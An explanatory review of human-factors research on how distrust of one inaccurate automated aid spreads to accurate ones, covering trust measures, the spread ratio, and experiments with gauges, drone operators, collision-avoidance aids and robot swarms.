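# How distrust spreads from one faulty automated aid to others: system-wide and component-specific trust

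## One operator, several aids: the question and how it is measured

People who run complex equipment often supervise several automated aids at once. An aid is an automated device or vehicle that gives its operator a recommendation, a warning or an identification. Examples are a gauge that flags abnormal readings and a drone that labels what its camera sees. One operator's aids can differ in accuracy, so researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked how one aid's mistakes affect trust in the accurate ones.

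*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes a simulation in which one operator supervises four drones. The drones fly themselves to targets that appear at random on a map, and automated target recognition software labels the vehicle in each drone's photograph as enemy or friendly. The operator can accept the label without looking at the photograph, or open the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding. Drone 1 labels 70% of its targets correctly, and the other three drones label all of theirs correctly.

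Suppose drone 1 has just called a friendly truck an enemy, its third mistake in ten targets. An operator with component-specific trust judges each aid on its own record, and so starts opening drone 1's photographs but keeps accepting the other three drones' labels without checking them. An operator with system-wide trust treats the four drones as one unit, so drone 1's errors lower the operator's trust in all of them. This operator starts opening every photograph and may overrule some labels that were right. If each drone reports ten more targets and every look takes the full 2.5 seconds, checking drone 1 alone takes 25 seconds and checking all four takes 100. The extra 75 seconds of checking catches no errors because drones 2, 3 and 4 make none, but the operator cannot be sure of that in advance.

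When an inaccurate aid lowers an operator's trust in the accurate aids alongside it, researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. The effect can be partial. For example, an operator may trust drone 1 least and still trust the other three somewhat less than before. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any such spillover as system-wide trust. On that reading, component-specific trust means no spillover, while system-wide trust covers everything from a slight dip in trust in the other aids to a complete collapse.

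### Trust, reliability and calibration

Most work in this area takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from what the operator does. In their account, beliefs about an aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

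An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. Trust is calibrated when it matches that reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) discusses the resulting behaviours of misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is leaving useful automation unused. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected the automatic controllers installed for them.

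With several aids, an operator can overtrust one and undertrust another at the same time. The four drones in Shaw's simulation have an average reliability of 92.5%. An operator who trusts every drone to exactly that degree has perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but overtrusts drone 1 by 22.5 percentage points and undertrusts each of the others by 7.5. Such trust lacks functional specificity, Lee and See's term for the degree to which a person's trust follows the capabilities of particular functions and modes instead of the whole system. The contrast between component-specific and system-wide trust applies the same idea to separate devices.

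### False alarms and misses

A reliability of 70% does not show whether the other 30% are false alarms or misses. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report something that is. If the label "enemy" counts as the drone's alarm, a friendly truck labeled "enemy" is a false alarm, and an enemy truck labeled "friendly" is a miss.

Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the aid gives an alarm. In the 2007 study *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for aircraft on a conflicting course, aided by a cockpit warning, while doing a steering task. Eighty aircraft appeared in each condition. The table gives the counts for the simple on-off version of the warning, first with a neutral threshold and then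 with a lower one that made alarms more frequent.

| | Conflict (46 aircraft) | No conflict (34 aircraft) | What the pilot's response shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit: 36, then 42 | False alarm: 10, then 16 | Compliance |
| Silence | Miss: 10, then 4 | Correct silence: 24, then 18 | Reliance |

The warning was right about 60 of 80 aircraft at both thresholds, a reliability of 75%, but the reliability of each signal changed. Lowering the threshold from neutral reduced the share of alarms that were true from 78% to 72% and raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. A pilot who adjusted perfectly to the lower threshold would trust the alarms a little less and the silences rather more.

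The labels in the last column come from Meyer's 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe an over-compliant operator as one who accepts every suggestion without confirming it, and an over-reliant operator as one who stops monitoring because no alarm has sounded. The distinction leads to the prediction that false alarms should reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and misses should reduce reliance. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* tested experimentally whether the two responses are independent.

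Much of the literature, including Lee and See, also uses "reliance" more loosely for any dependence on an aid. Meyer's narrower sense is more useful when an operator has several aids, because distrust could spread separately to the operator's responses to alarms and to silence. A gauge that keeps giving false alarms might make an operator slow to answer neighbouring gauges' alarms but no less willing to trust their silence. An experimenter who recorded only what operators did during silence would then find no spread.

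Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, note that designers of automated target recognition for drones set a low threshold for reporting, to reduce the risk of missing a target. This also causes more false alarms. An experiment whose faulty aid only misses things therefore represents this equipment less well than one whose faulty aid gives false alarms.

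### Ratings, behaviour and performance

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures in use, some physiological, such as heart rate and eye movements. Experiments with several aids rely mainly on ratings, behaviour and task performance.

A rating is the most direct of these measures, but participants must rate each aid separately, because a single score for "the system" cannot show whether trust in one part has affected trust in another. Lopez and colleagues used a simulated smart home in which automated assistants set the lights in four rooms. They asked participants to rate their trust in each room's aid, defined as belief in its accuracy, from 0 to 100. Participants will tolerate only about one question per aid. The most common published questionnaire has 12 items, so rating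 four drones would take 48 answers each time. Kohn and colleagues accept that single questions can work, but warn that researchers often invent their own without validating them. Ratings also either interrupt the task or come at the end and depend on memory.

An experimenter can record behaviour at every decision by counting how often the operator agrees with an aid, checks it (by opening a photograph, say) or overrides it. These counts give compliance and reliance as percentages. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compliance is the percentage of bags flagged by the aid that the screener rejected. A screener who rejects 30 of the 40 bags that an aid flags has a compliance of 75%. Reliance is the percentage of bags passed as clear by the aid that the screener also passed.

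Trust is difficult to infer from behaviour because it is only one influence on what people do. Kohn and colleagues point out that a busy operator may go along with an aid for lack of time, and that an operator with too little to do may check it to keep busy. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can both decide to use an aid when only one of them thinks it trustworthy. Having several aids makes the problem worse. Once drone 1 begins to fail, checking its photographs leaves the operator less time for drones 2, 3 and 4. Fewer checks on those three would look like steady or rising trust, although the operator may have become more suspicious of all of them. Ratings and behaviour can therefore indicate different levels of trust in the same session, and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several earlier studies in which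 the two differed. Experiments are more useful when they collect both.

Task performance, such as the share of targets the operator finally identifies correctly, is the most indirect measure. Kohn and colleagues accept it as a stand-in for trust only under strict control, where the aid is always right. Drones 2, 3 and 4 meet that condition, so every time the operator departs from their labels the answer is wrong, and accuracy equals the rate of agreement. Drone 1 is right only 70% of the time, so an operator who accepts all of its labels scores 70%. A suspicious operator who checks every photograph scores higher if they read the photographs well, but may score lower if they read them badly. The same score can therefore come from blind trust or deep distrust. Even with the accurate drones, an operator can reach the right answer from the photograph alone, without trusting the label.

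### Baselines and the spread ratio

A trust rating can show that distrust has spread from one aid to others only if there is something to compare it with. Suppose that after an hour with the four drones, an operator rates drones 2, 3 and 4, which have made no mistakes, at 80 out of 100. Drone 1's mistakes may have lowered those ratings, but people differ in how readily they trust machines, and this operator might have given any drone an 80 without them.

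Experimenters compare trust with and without a faulty aid in two ways. Shaw used separate groups, one working with a 70% reliable drone and three perfect ones, and the other with four perfect drones. Lopez and colleagues followed the same people over two blocks of trials. All four lighting aids were perfectly reliable in the first block, and one fell to 60% in the second. Comparing participants with their own baseline removes differences between people, but their trust might have drifted anyway through boredom, fatigue or practice. A separate group without a fault accounts for drift, but this design needs enough participants for the differences between people to even out.

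Both can also contribute to the same drop in ratings. For example, ratings of the accurate drones might fall from 90 to 80 after drone 1 starts to fail, while ratings from a group with no faulty drone fall from 90 to 86 over the same period. The fault would then account for only 6 of the 10 points.

Comparing trust in the faulty aid with trust in the accurate ones at the end of a session shows whether the operator distinguishes between them, but not whether distrust has spread. If the operator rates trust in drone 1, the faulty one, at 50 and in the others at 80, trust in the others may have fallen 10 points because of drone 1, or not at all.

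Once both falls are known, dividing one by the other gives the spread ratio:

spread ratio = average fall in trust in the accurate aids ÷ fall in trust in the faulty aid

Each fall in trust is measured against a baseline or a comparison group without the fault. If trust in the faulty aid falls by 40 points and trust in the accurate aids falls by 10 points on average, the spread ratio is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, so the accurate aids have lost a quarter as much trust as the faulty one. A ratio of 0 means the accurate aids have lost no trust, so trust is purely component-specific. A ratio of 1 means they have lost as much as the faulty aid, so the operator no longer distinguishes between them in this respect. A negative ratio means trust in the accurate aids has risen, as might happen if they look better in comparison with the faulty one.

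Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) computed the two falls in trust separately in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* They asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and gave a control group the same flight without the failure. They then subtracted each participant's ratings from the control group's average, once for the masks and once for the other devices on board, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. Their scale ran from −3 to +3, but the ratio has no units, so their results can be compared at least roughly with those of a study that uses a scale from 0 to 100.

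The ratio is unreliable when trust in the faulty aid barely moves, because the divisor is close to zero and small chance variations in the data produce large ratios. Falls of 2 points and 1 point, for example, give 0.5 but are hardly evidence of contagion. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the loss, since falls of 40 and 10 give the same 0.25 as falls of 8 and 2. A ratio from ratings may not match one from checking or agreement in the same experiment, for the same reasons that those measures diverge.

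### How the question arose

The problem grew out of studies of process control in the early 1990s, in which John Lee and Neville Moray had people supervise a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems that could run automatically or by hand. They mainly studied how trust changes and when operators take over manually, but having several subsystems also let them look at trust in each one. Much of the later work on warnings, including Meyer's, dealt with an operator and a single aid. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), a conference paper, explicitly contrasted component-specific and system-wide trust as rival hypotheses and tested them on people monitoring two gauges during a simulated drone flight. The journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, followed in December 2009, and later experiments with gauges,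 drones and household devices took their terms from its title.

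## The case that distrust spreads: experiments with gauges

The view that distrust spreads comes mainly from Stephen Rice, who studies trust in aviation automation, and a changing group of co-authors. Keller and Rice hold that operators combine their experience of all their aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system, rather than judging each aid separately. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, likewise describe a single level of trust that covers every aid. If one gauge's aid is always right and its neighbour's is right 75% of the time, an operator who merges the two records treats both aids as right 87.5% of the time.

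The group's later papers sometimes make a stronger claim. Rice and colleagues write that once operators judge one aid unreliable, they treat all the others as unreliable too, and Winter, Rice and Reid use similar wording in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. Taken literally, this means trust in the perfect aid would fall to 75%. The gauge experiments test all versions of the claim against component-specific trust, under which trust in the perfect aid would not fall. They are therefore better evidence that distrust spreads than of how far it spreads.

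### Two gauges during a simulated drone flight

Keller and Rice had participants track a moving target on the screen, a task that stood in for flying a drone, while watching two gauges below the flight display for system failures. Each gauge had its own aid, and participants could follow its advice or ignore it. The conference version of the experiment had 36 participants. According to Winter and colleagues, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition.

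Participants trusted a perfect aid less when the aid on the other gauge was unreliable. Keller and Rice concluded that people had formed one estimate for the pair instead of evaluating the gauges independently.

The pull-down effect alone does not establish that participants held a single estimate for both aids. If they did, they would respond to both in the same way, and the spread ratio would be 1. Lopez and colleagues, who had no part in the gauge experiments, interpret them as showing that the reliable aids lost less trust than the faulty one. On this reading, the ratio was between 0 and 1, so the experiments support some contagion, and the single estimate is at best an approximation.

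The design also allowed several explanations other than a general tendency to merge aids. The unreliable aid made up half of the two-gauge system, as Winter and colleagues acknowledge, and a person might reasonably be wary of equipment when half of it is faulty. Participants were also busy with the tracking task, so they may have lacked the attention to follow each aid's record. Unless someone told them how reliable each aid was, they had to work it out from a limited number of cases. Later experiments examined each of these points.

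### Four gauges and a single task

In a 2010 follow-up, Rice and Geels doubled the number of gauges to four, which raised the ratio of perfect to imperfect aids from 1:1 to 3:1. They also dropped the second task. If people had treated the aids as one only because flying left them no attention to spare, they should now have been able to judge each aid separately. To see whether the type of error mattered, Rice and Geels changed the errors from false alarms to misses. Distrust still spread, and Rice and colleagues describe the results as similar to those of the two-gauge experiment.

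The follow-up also tested whether participants showed system-wide trust because they didn't know how reliable each aid was. Winter and colleagues report that participants who received accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability still showed system-wide trust. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, found the same in a four-gauge task with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern. The two four-gauge reports share authors and have nearly the same design, so counting them as two independent confirmations would be unwise.

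Performance improved even though the pattern of trust stayed much the same. Overall performance can rise without any change in how people rank the aids. For example, feedback might make a participant read all four gauges more carefully, or the news that most of the aids are perfect might make the participant readier to accept advice from any of them. Either change would produce more correct answers without making the participant accept the three perfect aids' advice while checking the fourth, which is what the information called for. Shaw, summarising this work, notes that accuracy rose when participants knew that the aids were perfectly reliable, but that system-wide trust remained the dominant strategy.

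This is probably the most informative result in the series. An operator who has seen one aid fail, and knows little about the others, has some reason to be careful with all of them. Much of that reason disappears once the experimenter has said that the other three never err. Telling participants this was not enough to make them judge the aids separately, so ignorance of the reliabilities cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may have doubted the figures, or failed to apply them to each gauge during the task. They may also have lost track of which aid had erred, which is possible in other experiments too.

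Agreement rates probably understate the support for Rice's view. A participant who distrusts a perfect aid, checks the gauge and reads it correctly will still agree with the aid. The checking takes time but doesn't change the agreement rate. Spreading distrust therefore lowers agreement only when it leads people to reject correct advice. Response times are more sensitive to checking, and Lopez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that system-wide trust can make people respond more slowly with reliable aids, check more and perform worse.

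### Eight gauges with one faulty aid

The largest version had eight gauges. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, made the first gauge's aid 70% reliable and the other seven perfect. The faulty aid gave false alarms for some participants and missed failures for others. The journal article on the eight-gauge work is Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark's *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Rice and colleagues add that the first aid was perfect in some conditions, as a baseline, and that the sample was larger than in the earlier studies. Participants still trusted the seven perfect aids less when the first one was faulty.

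Increasing the number of gauges from two to four and then eight matters because it reduces the faulty share of the system from a half to a quarter and then an eighth. Someone who distrusts the whole system is wrong about one aid when there are two, but about seven when there are eight. The objection that half the equipment was faulty applies only to the first experiment, and the effect persisted in the later ones.

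The larger systems also make the theory's predictions more distinct. The table shows how much, in percent, an operator following one of four simple rules would trust a perfect aid if one other aid in the system were 70% reliable and the rest were perfect. All the aids are assumed to handle the same number of cases.

| How the operator forms trust in a perfect aid | Two aids | Four aids | Eight aids |
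|---|---|---|---|
| From that aid's own record | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half from its own record, half from the system average | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| From the system average alone | 85 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| From the worst aid in the system | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under plain averaging, the loss of trust in a perfect aid falls from 15 points with two aids to less than 4 with eight. A loss that small would be hard to detect among the ordinary differences between people. Rice's group still found contagion with eight gauges, possibly because their larger sample picked up a small effect. Another possible explanation is that operators give errors more weight than their share of cases, which would put the true rule somewhere between averaging the aids and judging them all by the worst one. Both explanations predict a loss of trust, so telling them apart would require measuring its size at two, four and eight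 gauges, with the same faulty aid and the same type of error. The three designs don't allow that comparison because they differed in more than the number of gauges.

The eight-gauge experiment answers the objection about the share of gauges that are faulty, but it makes confusion between gauges more likely, because the records of eight gauges are harder to remember than those of two.

### False alarms spread further than misses

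Both types of error reduced trust in the seven perfect aids, but Tunstall and colleagues found that false alarms reduced it more, in both compliance and reliance. The loss of reliance is surprising because false alarms give no reason to distrust an aid's silence. An operator who starts checking the fifth gauge while its aid is silent has extended the distrust from one gauge to another and from alarms to silence.

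An earlier experiment with only one aid shows distrust carrying over from the aid's alarms to its silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed 40 failures in the 80 trials that counted. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and two more had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The experimenters told each group which kind of error to expect.

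As Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts, misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed failures answered its true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first.

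False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on steering whenever the aid was silent. But they steered significantly worse during silence than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking down at the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

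Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons, and each could also apply to a panel of gauges. The simplest is the number of interruptions. The aid that gave false alarms sounded 72 times in 80 trials, against 40 times for the perfect aid and 8 times for the one that missed failures. Frequent alarms may draw attention to the gauge whether or not the operator trusts them. In an eight-gauge panel, an aid prone to false alarms will also sound more often than one prone to misses, so distraction rather than distrust could explain some of the difference that Tunstall and colleagues found. Dixon and colleagues suggest testing this by equalising the number of attention-grabbing events across conditions.

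Another possible explanation is that false alarms are more conspicuous than misses. The operator sees a false alarm at once and often finds it annoying, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms therefore lower the operator's trust in general, so that the operator sees the automation as simply error-prone and stops distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Such an operator could easily stop distinguishing between gauges too, so this explanation fits contagion best. But it can't rest only on misses going unnoticed. In the one-gauge experiment, students went along with the aid's silence in just 5% of the trials in which it missed a failure, so they caught nearly all of its misses. With eight gauges, more misses would probably go unnoticed.

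Finally, operators who expect a dubious alarm may look at the gauge beforehand to be ready for it. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because looking early should have sped up the students' decisions, which were in fact slower.

The difference matters for drones because their target recognition software has a low threshold for reporting targets, so it tends to give false alarms, the type of error that spreads distrust more.

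### Beyond the laboratory gauges

Rice co-authored every multi-gauge experiment described above, and Winter and colleagues concede that the participants in the two-, four- and eight-gauge studies all came from one university. The same group has since looked for the effect in other populations, using surveys about imagined events such as the flight on which the oxygen masks drop by mistake. These surveys test a looser version of the theory. Participants in the gauge experiments could see the perfect aids being right repeatedly. Survey respondents knew only about the oxygen masks and had no evidence about the landing gear, so their distrust of it cannot come from merging several records.

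The surveys give effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By a common rule of thumb, a value of 0.14 or more counts as large.

| Survey | Participants | Imagined fault | Effect of the fault on trust (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | 98, Europe | Oxygen masks | 0.09 |
| Rice and colleagues, first survey | 94, United States | Oxygen masks | 0.37 |
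| Rice and colleagues, second survey | 120, United States | Low-fuel light in a rental car | 0.33 |
| Mehta and Rice, faulty device left out | 392, India and United States | Oxygen masks | 0.18 |

The first three figures overstate the case for contagion because they include the loss of trust in the device that failed. Mehta and Rice's figure is the cleanest because it excludes the failed masks. It covers people as well as devices, and participants also lost trust in the pilots, the cabin crew, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive.

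The surveys found different results on how evenly distrust spreads. Among the Europeans, trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks, which implies a spread ratio close to 1. In both American surveys by Rice and colleagues, trust fell much more for some devices than for others, so a single level of trust for the whole system does not describe those answers well.

Feelings seem to account for part of the spread of distrust. Rice and colleagues tested about a dozen personal characteristics, including age, income and knowledge of automation. Only how negatively a person felt when automation fails predicted how much trust they withdrew from the devices that had not failed. It explained 21% of the variation in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. Mehta and Rice asked participants how the scenario made them feel and estimated how much of the lost trust those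 feelings accounted for. For the Indian participants' ratings of the other devices, the total effect of the fault was −0.35 in standardised units. The path through emotion accounts for −0.17 of that (−0.447 × 0.383), or about half. However, participants reported their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so the lost trust may have caused some of the bad feeling.

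## The case that distrust spreads: experiments with drones and swarms

Researchers outside Rice's group have since looked for the pull-down effect in simulated drone operations, where the operator's job is much more complex than reading a gauge. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, used the simulation in which one operator supervises four drones and can check their labels against photographs. Shaw described the work again in a final report to the US Air Force. The two accounts emphasize different lessons but appear to cover the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

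### The four-drone experiment

Shaw reports on 161 students in four groups. Two groups worked with three perfect drones and drone 1, which was 70% reliable. The other two worked with four perfect drones. The experimenters told one group in each pair how accurate every drone was and gave them feedback after each response. The other group in each pair received neither.

The informed participants knew enough to treat the drones separately, checking drone 1's labels and accepting the rest. The feedback also discouraged needless suspicion, because participants found out immediately when they overruled an accurate drone.

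The uninformed participants had much less information about the drones' accuracy. Those who accepted drone 1's labels without checking the photographs never learned that three in ten were wrong, and those who checked could misread a photograph and blame the drone. Suppose a participant opens every photograph and reads 90% of them correctly. An accurate drone's labels will match the participant's readings 90% of the time, and drone 1's will match 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The participant sees a gap of 24 points instead of the real 30, and someone who opens only some of the photographs has fewer chances to notice it.

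Shaw predicted that one inaccurate drone would lower trust in all four equally, and that informing participants would make their trust differ somewhat between drones. Among the uninformed participants with a faulty drone, trust ratings and checking were roughly uniform across the four drones. Informed participants gave ratings that followed the drones' actual reliability more closely. Information made less difference to accuracy. When drone 1 was faulty, the informed group correctly identified slightly more targets than the uninformed group, but the pattern across the drones was similar.

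Participants were also significantly more accurate with drones 2, 3 and 4 than with drone 1. This gap suggests that the labels influenced them, because people who went by the photographs alone should have done about equally well with all four drones, provided the photographs were equally clear. The gap does not show that trust was component-specific, since a person who accepted every label without checking the photographs would also do better with the accurate drones.

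### How the two accounts fit together

In the 2016 paper, Walliser and colleagues emphasise that distrust spread even among informed participants. Those with a faulty drone were less accurate, checked the labels more often and spent longer on the photographs. They also rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although these never erred. In the final report, Shaw puts more weight on the benefit of information, which made trust ratings more specific to each drone, but adds that this did not improve performance.

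The accounts differ mainly because they rest on different comparisons.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the accurate drones by informed participants, with and without a faulty drone 1 | Did distrust spread? | Yes, ratings were lower with the fault |
| Drone 1 against the others, informed group with the fault | Did participants tell the drones apart? | Yes, in their ratings |
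| Drone 1 against the others, uninformed group with the fault | Did participants tell the drones apart? | Hardly, in either ratings or checking |
| Informed against uninformed participants, both with the fault | Did information help? | Trust became more specific, with little gain in accuracy |

These results are compatible. In an invented example, an informed participant might rate drone 1 at 45 and the others at 85, where a similar participant with four good drones would have rated them all at 95. The first participant tells the drones apart but still trusts the accurate ones 10 points less than the second does. The spread ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. Shaw also accepts that information did not eliminate system-wide trust, and concludes that even perfect knowledge of the drones' performance may not do so.

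The ratings are the clearest evidence of contagion in the 2016 paper because they concern the accurate drones. The other three effects could come partly from drone 1 itself. If informed participants opened all of drone 1's photographs and nobody opened any others, the overall rate of checking would rise from 0 to 25% without any distrust spreading. Similarly, a participant who accepted every label would be right on 92.5% of targets instead of 100%. However, Shaw's results for each drone also point to some pull-down in accuracy, slightly weaker among the informed participants.

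The uninformed group's uniform ratings are weaker evidence of spreading distrust than they seem, because people who hadn't noticed anything wrong would also rate all four drones alike. Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison with the uninformed group whose drones were all accurate, but Walliser and colleagues report their four effects for informed participants. If many uninformed participants missed the fault, the information may have both given people a reason for distrust, by revealing that drone 1 was unreliable, and limited how far that distrust spread, by indicating that the other drones were reliable.

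The informed groups therefore provide the better test of Rice's theory. In the gauge experiments, participants may have lost track of which aid had erred. That is less likely when the experimenter has named the faulty drone and gives feedback after every response. Both informed groups were also told that drones 2, 3 and 4 were always right, but the group with a faulty drone 1 still trusted those three less.

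The reason more specific ratings did not bring better performance is less clear. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so some may have formed their views of the drones too late to act on them. Others may have repeated the figures they had heard. That could explain why ratings became more specific, but not why the accurate drones lost trust, because anyone repeating the figures would have rated those drones at 100. Participants could also have kept checking out of habit. Once drone 1 had given them a reason to open photographs, opening all of them was a simple routine, and each look took no more than 2.5 seconds.

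The experiment does not show which kind of information helped, because the same participants received both the accuracy figures and the feedback. It also used only one type of drone. Shaw suggests comparing four identical drones with four different ones, and notes that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only if the components differ in function. Expertise may also matter. The participants were students, whereas PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes experienced pilots for whom an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce trust in the reliable ones.

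In 2016, Walliser and colleagues recommended carefully designed cues and training to limit the spread of distrust. In a 2023 journal article, *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents*, the same three researchers examined how common this spread is and how it might be reduced.

### Attention to displays of unequal reliability

If people trust each aid on its own record, they should watch the least reliable one most closely. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. They had 96 participants monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each participant worked under both low and high workload while the experimenters tracked their eye movements.

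Participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. If the displays handled equal numbers of cases, the least reliable one produced 60% of the errors, the middle one 30% and the most reliable one 10%. Matching those proportions exactly isn't necessarily ideal, but an equal split doesn't reflect the differences at all. Participants also detected failures at about the same rate on all three displays. People who trusted the most reliable display and neglected it would have caught fewer of its failures. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that system-wide trust is the default for people monitoring several displays.

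This is useful support from researchers outside Rice's group, but it concerns whether people distinguish between aids rather than whether a bad aid lowers trust in a good one. Every participant had the same mix of displays, so there was no baseline in which all three were highly reliable. People might have watched the best display just as closely if the others had been equally good. A fixed habit of scanning from one display to the next would also produce equal attention, without a judgement about trust. The eye movements and detection rates are not independent evidence, since someone who watches three displays equally will tend to catch a similar share of the failures on each.

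Participants may also have had trouble learning how much the displays differed. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures overall when workload was high. Suppose half of each display's errors are misses, and a participant overlooks 50% of the misses and 20% of the false alarms. The 70% display will then seem to be right 80.5% of the time, and the 95% display almost 97%. The apparent gap between the best and worst displays is about 16 points instead of 25. With a difference that small, and several displays to watch, a participant could easily treat them alike.

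The same result supports one explanation for why false alarms spread distrust further than misses in the eight-gauge experiment. People with several aids to watch may overlook more of the misses, and a miss they don't notice can't reduce their trust in any aid.

### Two drones and a collision-avoidance aid

*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, spring 2026), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, tested the pull-down effect more directly. Participants monitored two drones flying to their goals while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. The experiment compared drone reliabilities of 60% and 90%, and false alarms with misses. A low-reliability drone made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

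The clearest evidence from the four-drone experiment came from participants' ratings. In Jackson's experiment, trust and use both fell, so the result does not depend on self-reports.

The simple rules for combining aids' records predict different levels of trust in the perfect drone. An operator who judged it on its own record would trust it completely, whatever the other drone did. An operator who averaged the two drones' records would trust it 95% if the other drone was right 90% of the time, and 80% if the other was right 60% of the time. An operator who judged both drones by the worse one would trust it 90% and 60% in those cases. Jackson's finding counts against the first rule, but choosing between the other two would require knowing how much trust dropped.

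Comparing 60% with 90% reliability also tends to understate contagion, because even the 90% drone makes mistakes. If those mistakes already lower trust in the perfect drone, part of the loss occurs in both conditions, and the comparison doesn't measure it. A baseline with two perfect drones would capture the full loss.

The experiment shares two weaknesses with the first gauge study: one of only two aids was unreliable, and a second task competed for the participants' attention. The second task makes the cause harder to identify, but it also makes the result more relevant to practice, because real operators usually have other work too.

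### Swarms that lose some of their robots

Each robot in a swarm follows simple local rules, such as adjusting its movement to that of its nearest neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from these adjustments. An operator may direct the swarm as a whole but does not supervise every robot. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several universities have used swarms to study whether faults in some robots reduce trust in the whole group.

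*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, by Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, describes a 2020 experiment led by August Capiola. Participants watched recordings of robot swarms searching for targets while between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and rated how willing they would be to rely on the swarm in a future search. They were more willing when fewer robots had degraded. However, they only watched and had nothing to lose if the swarm did badly.

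In their own 2021 study, Hamdan and colleagues let participants intervene and paid them 10 cents for each target found, on top of an hourly fee. Each swarm of 256 robots searched for 50 targets over three minutes. After one minute, some robots degraded, and from then on the participant could change the swarm's heading once. All 23 participants went through six levels of degradation in random order.

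After each search, participants rated the swarm's trustworthiness and their intention to rely on it, both on scales from 1 to 5. One statement they rated was "The swarm was reliable in the target foraging task." The researchers also timed how long participants waited before redirecting the swarm, reasoning that a quick intervention might mean they had lost trust in it.

| Robots degraded | Approximate number | Trustworthiness | Intention to rely | Average wait before redirecting (seconds) |
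|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 |
| 10% | 26 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 |
| 15% | 38 | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 |
| 20% | 51 | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 |
| 25% | 64 | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 |
| 50% | 128 | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 |

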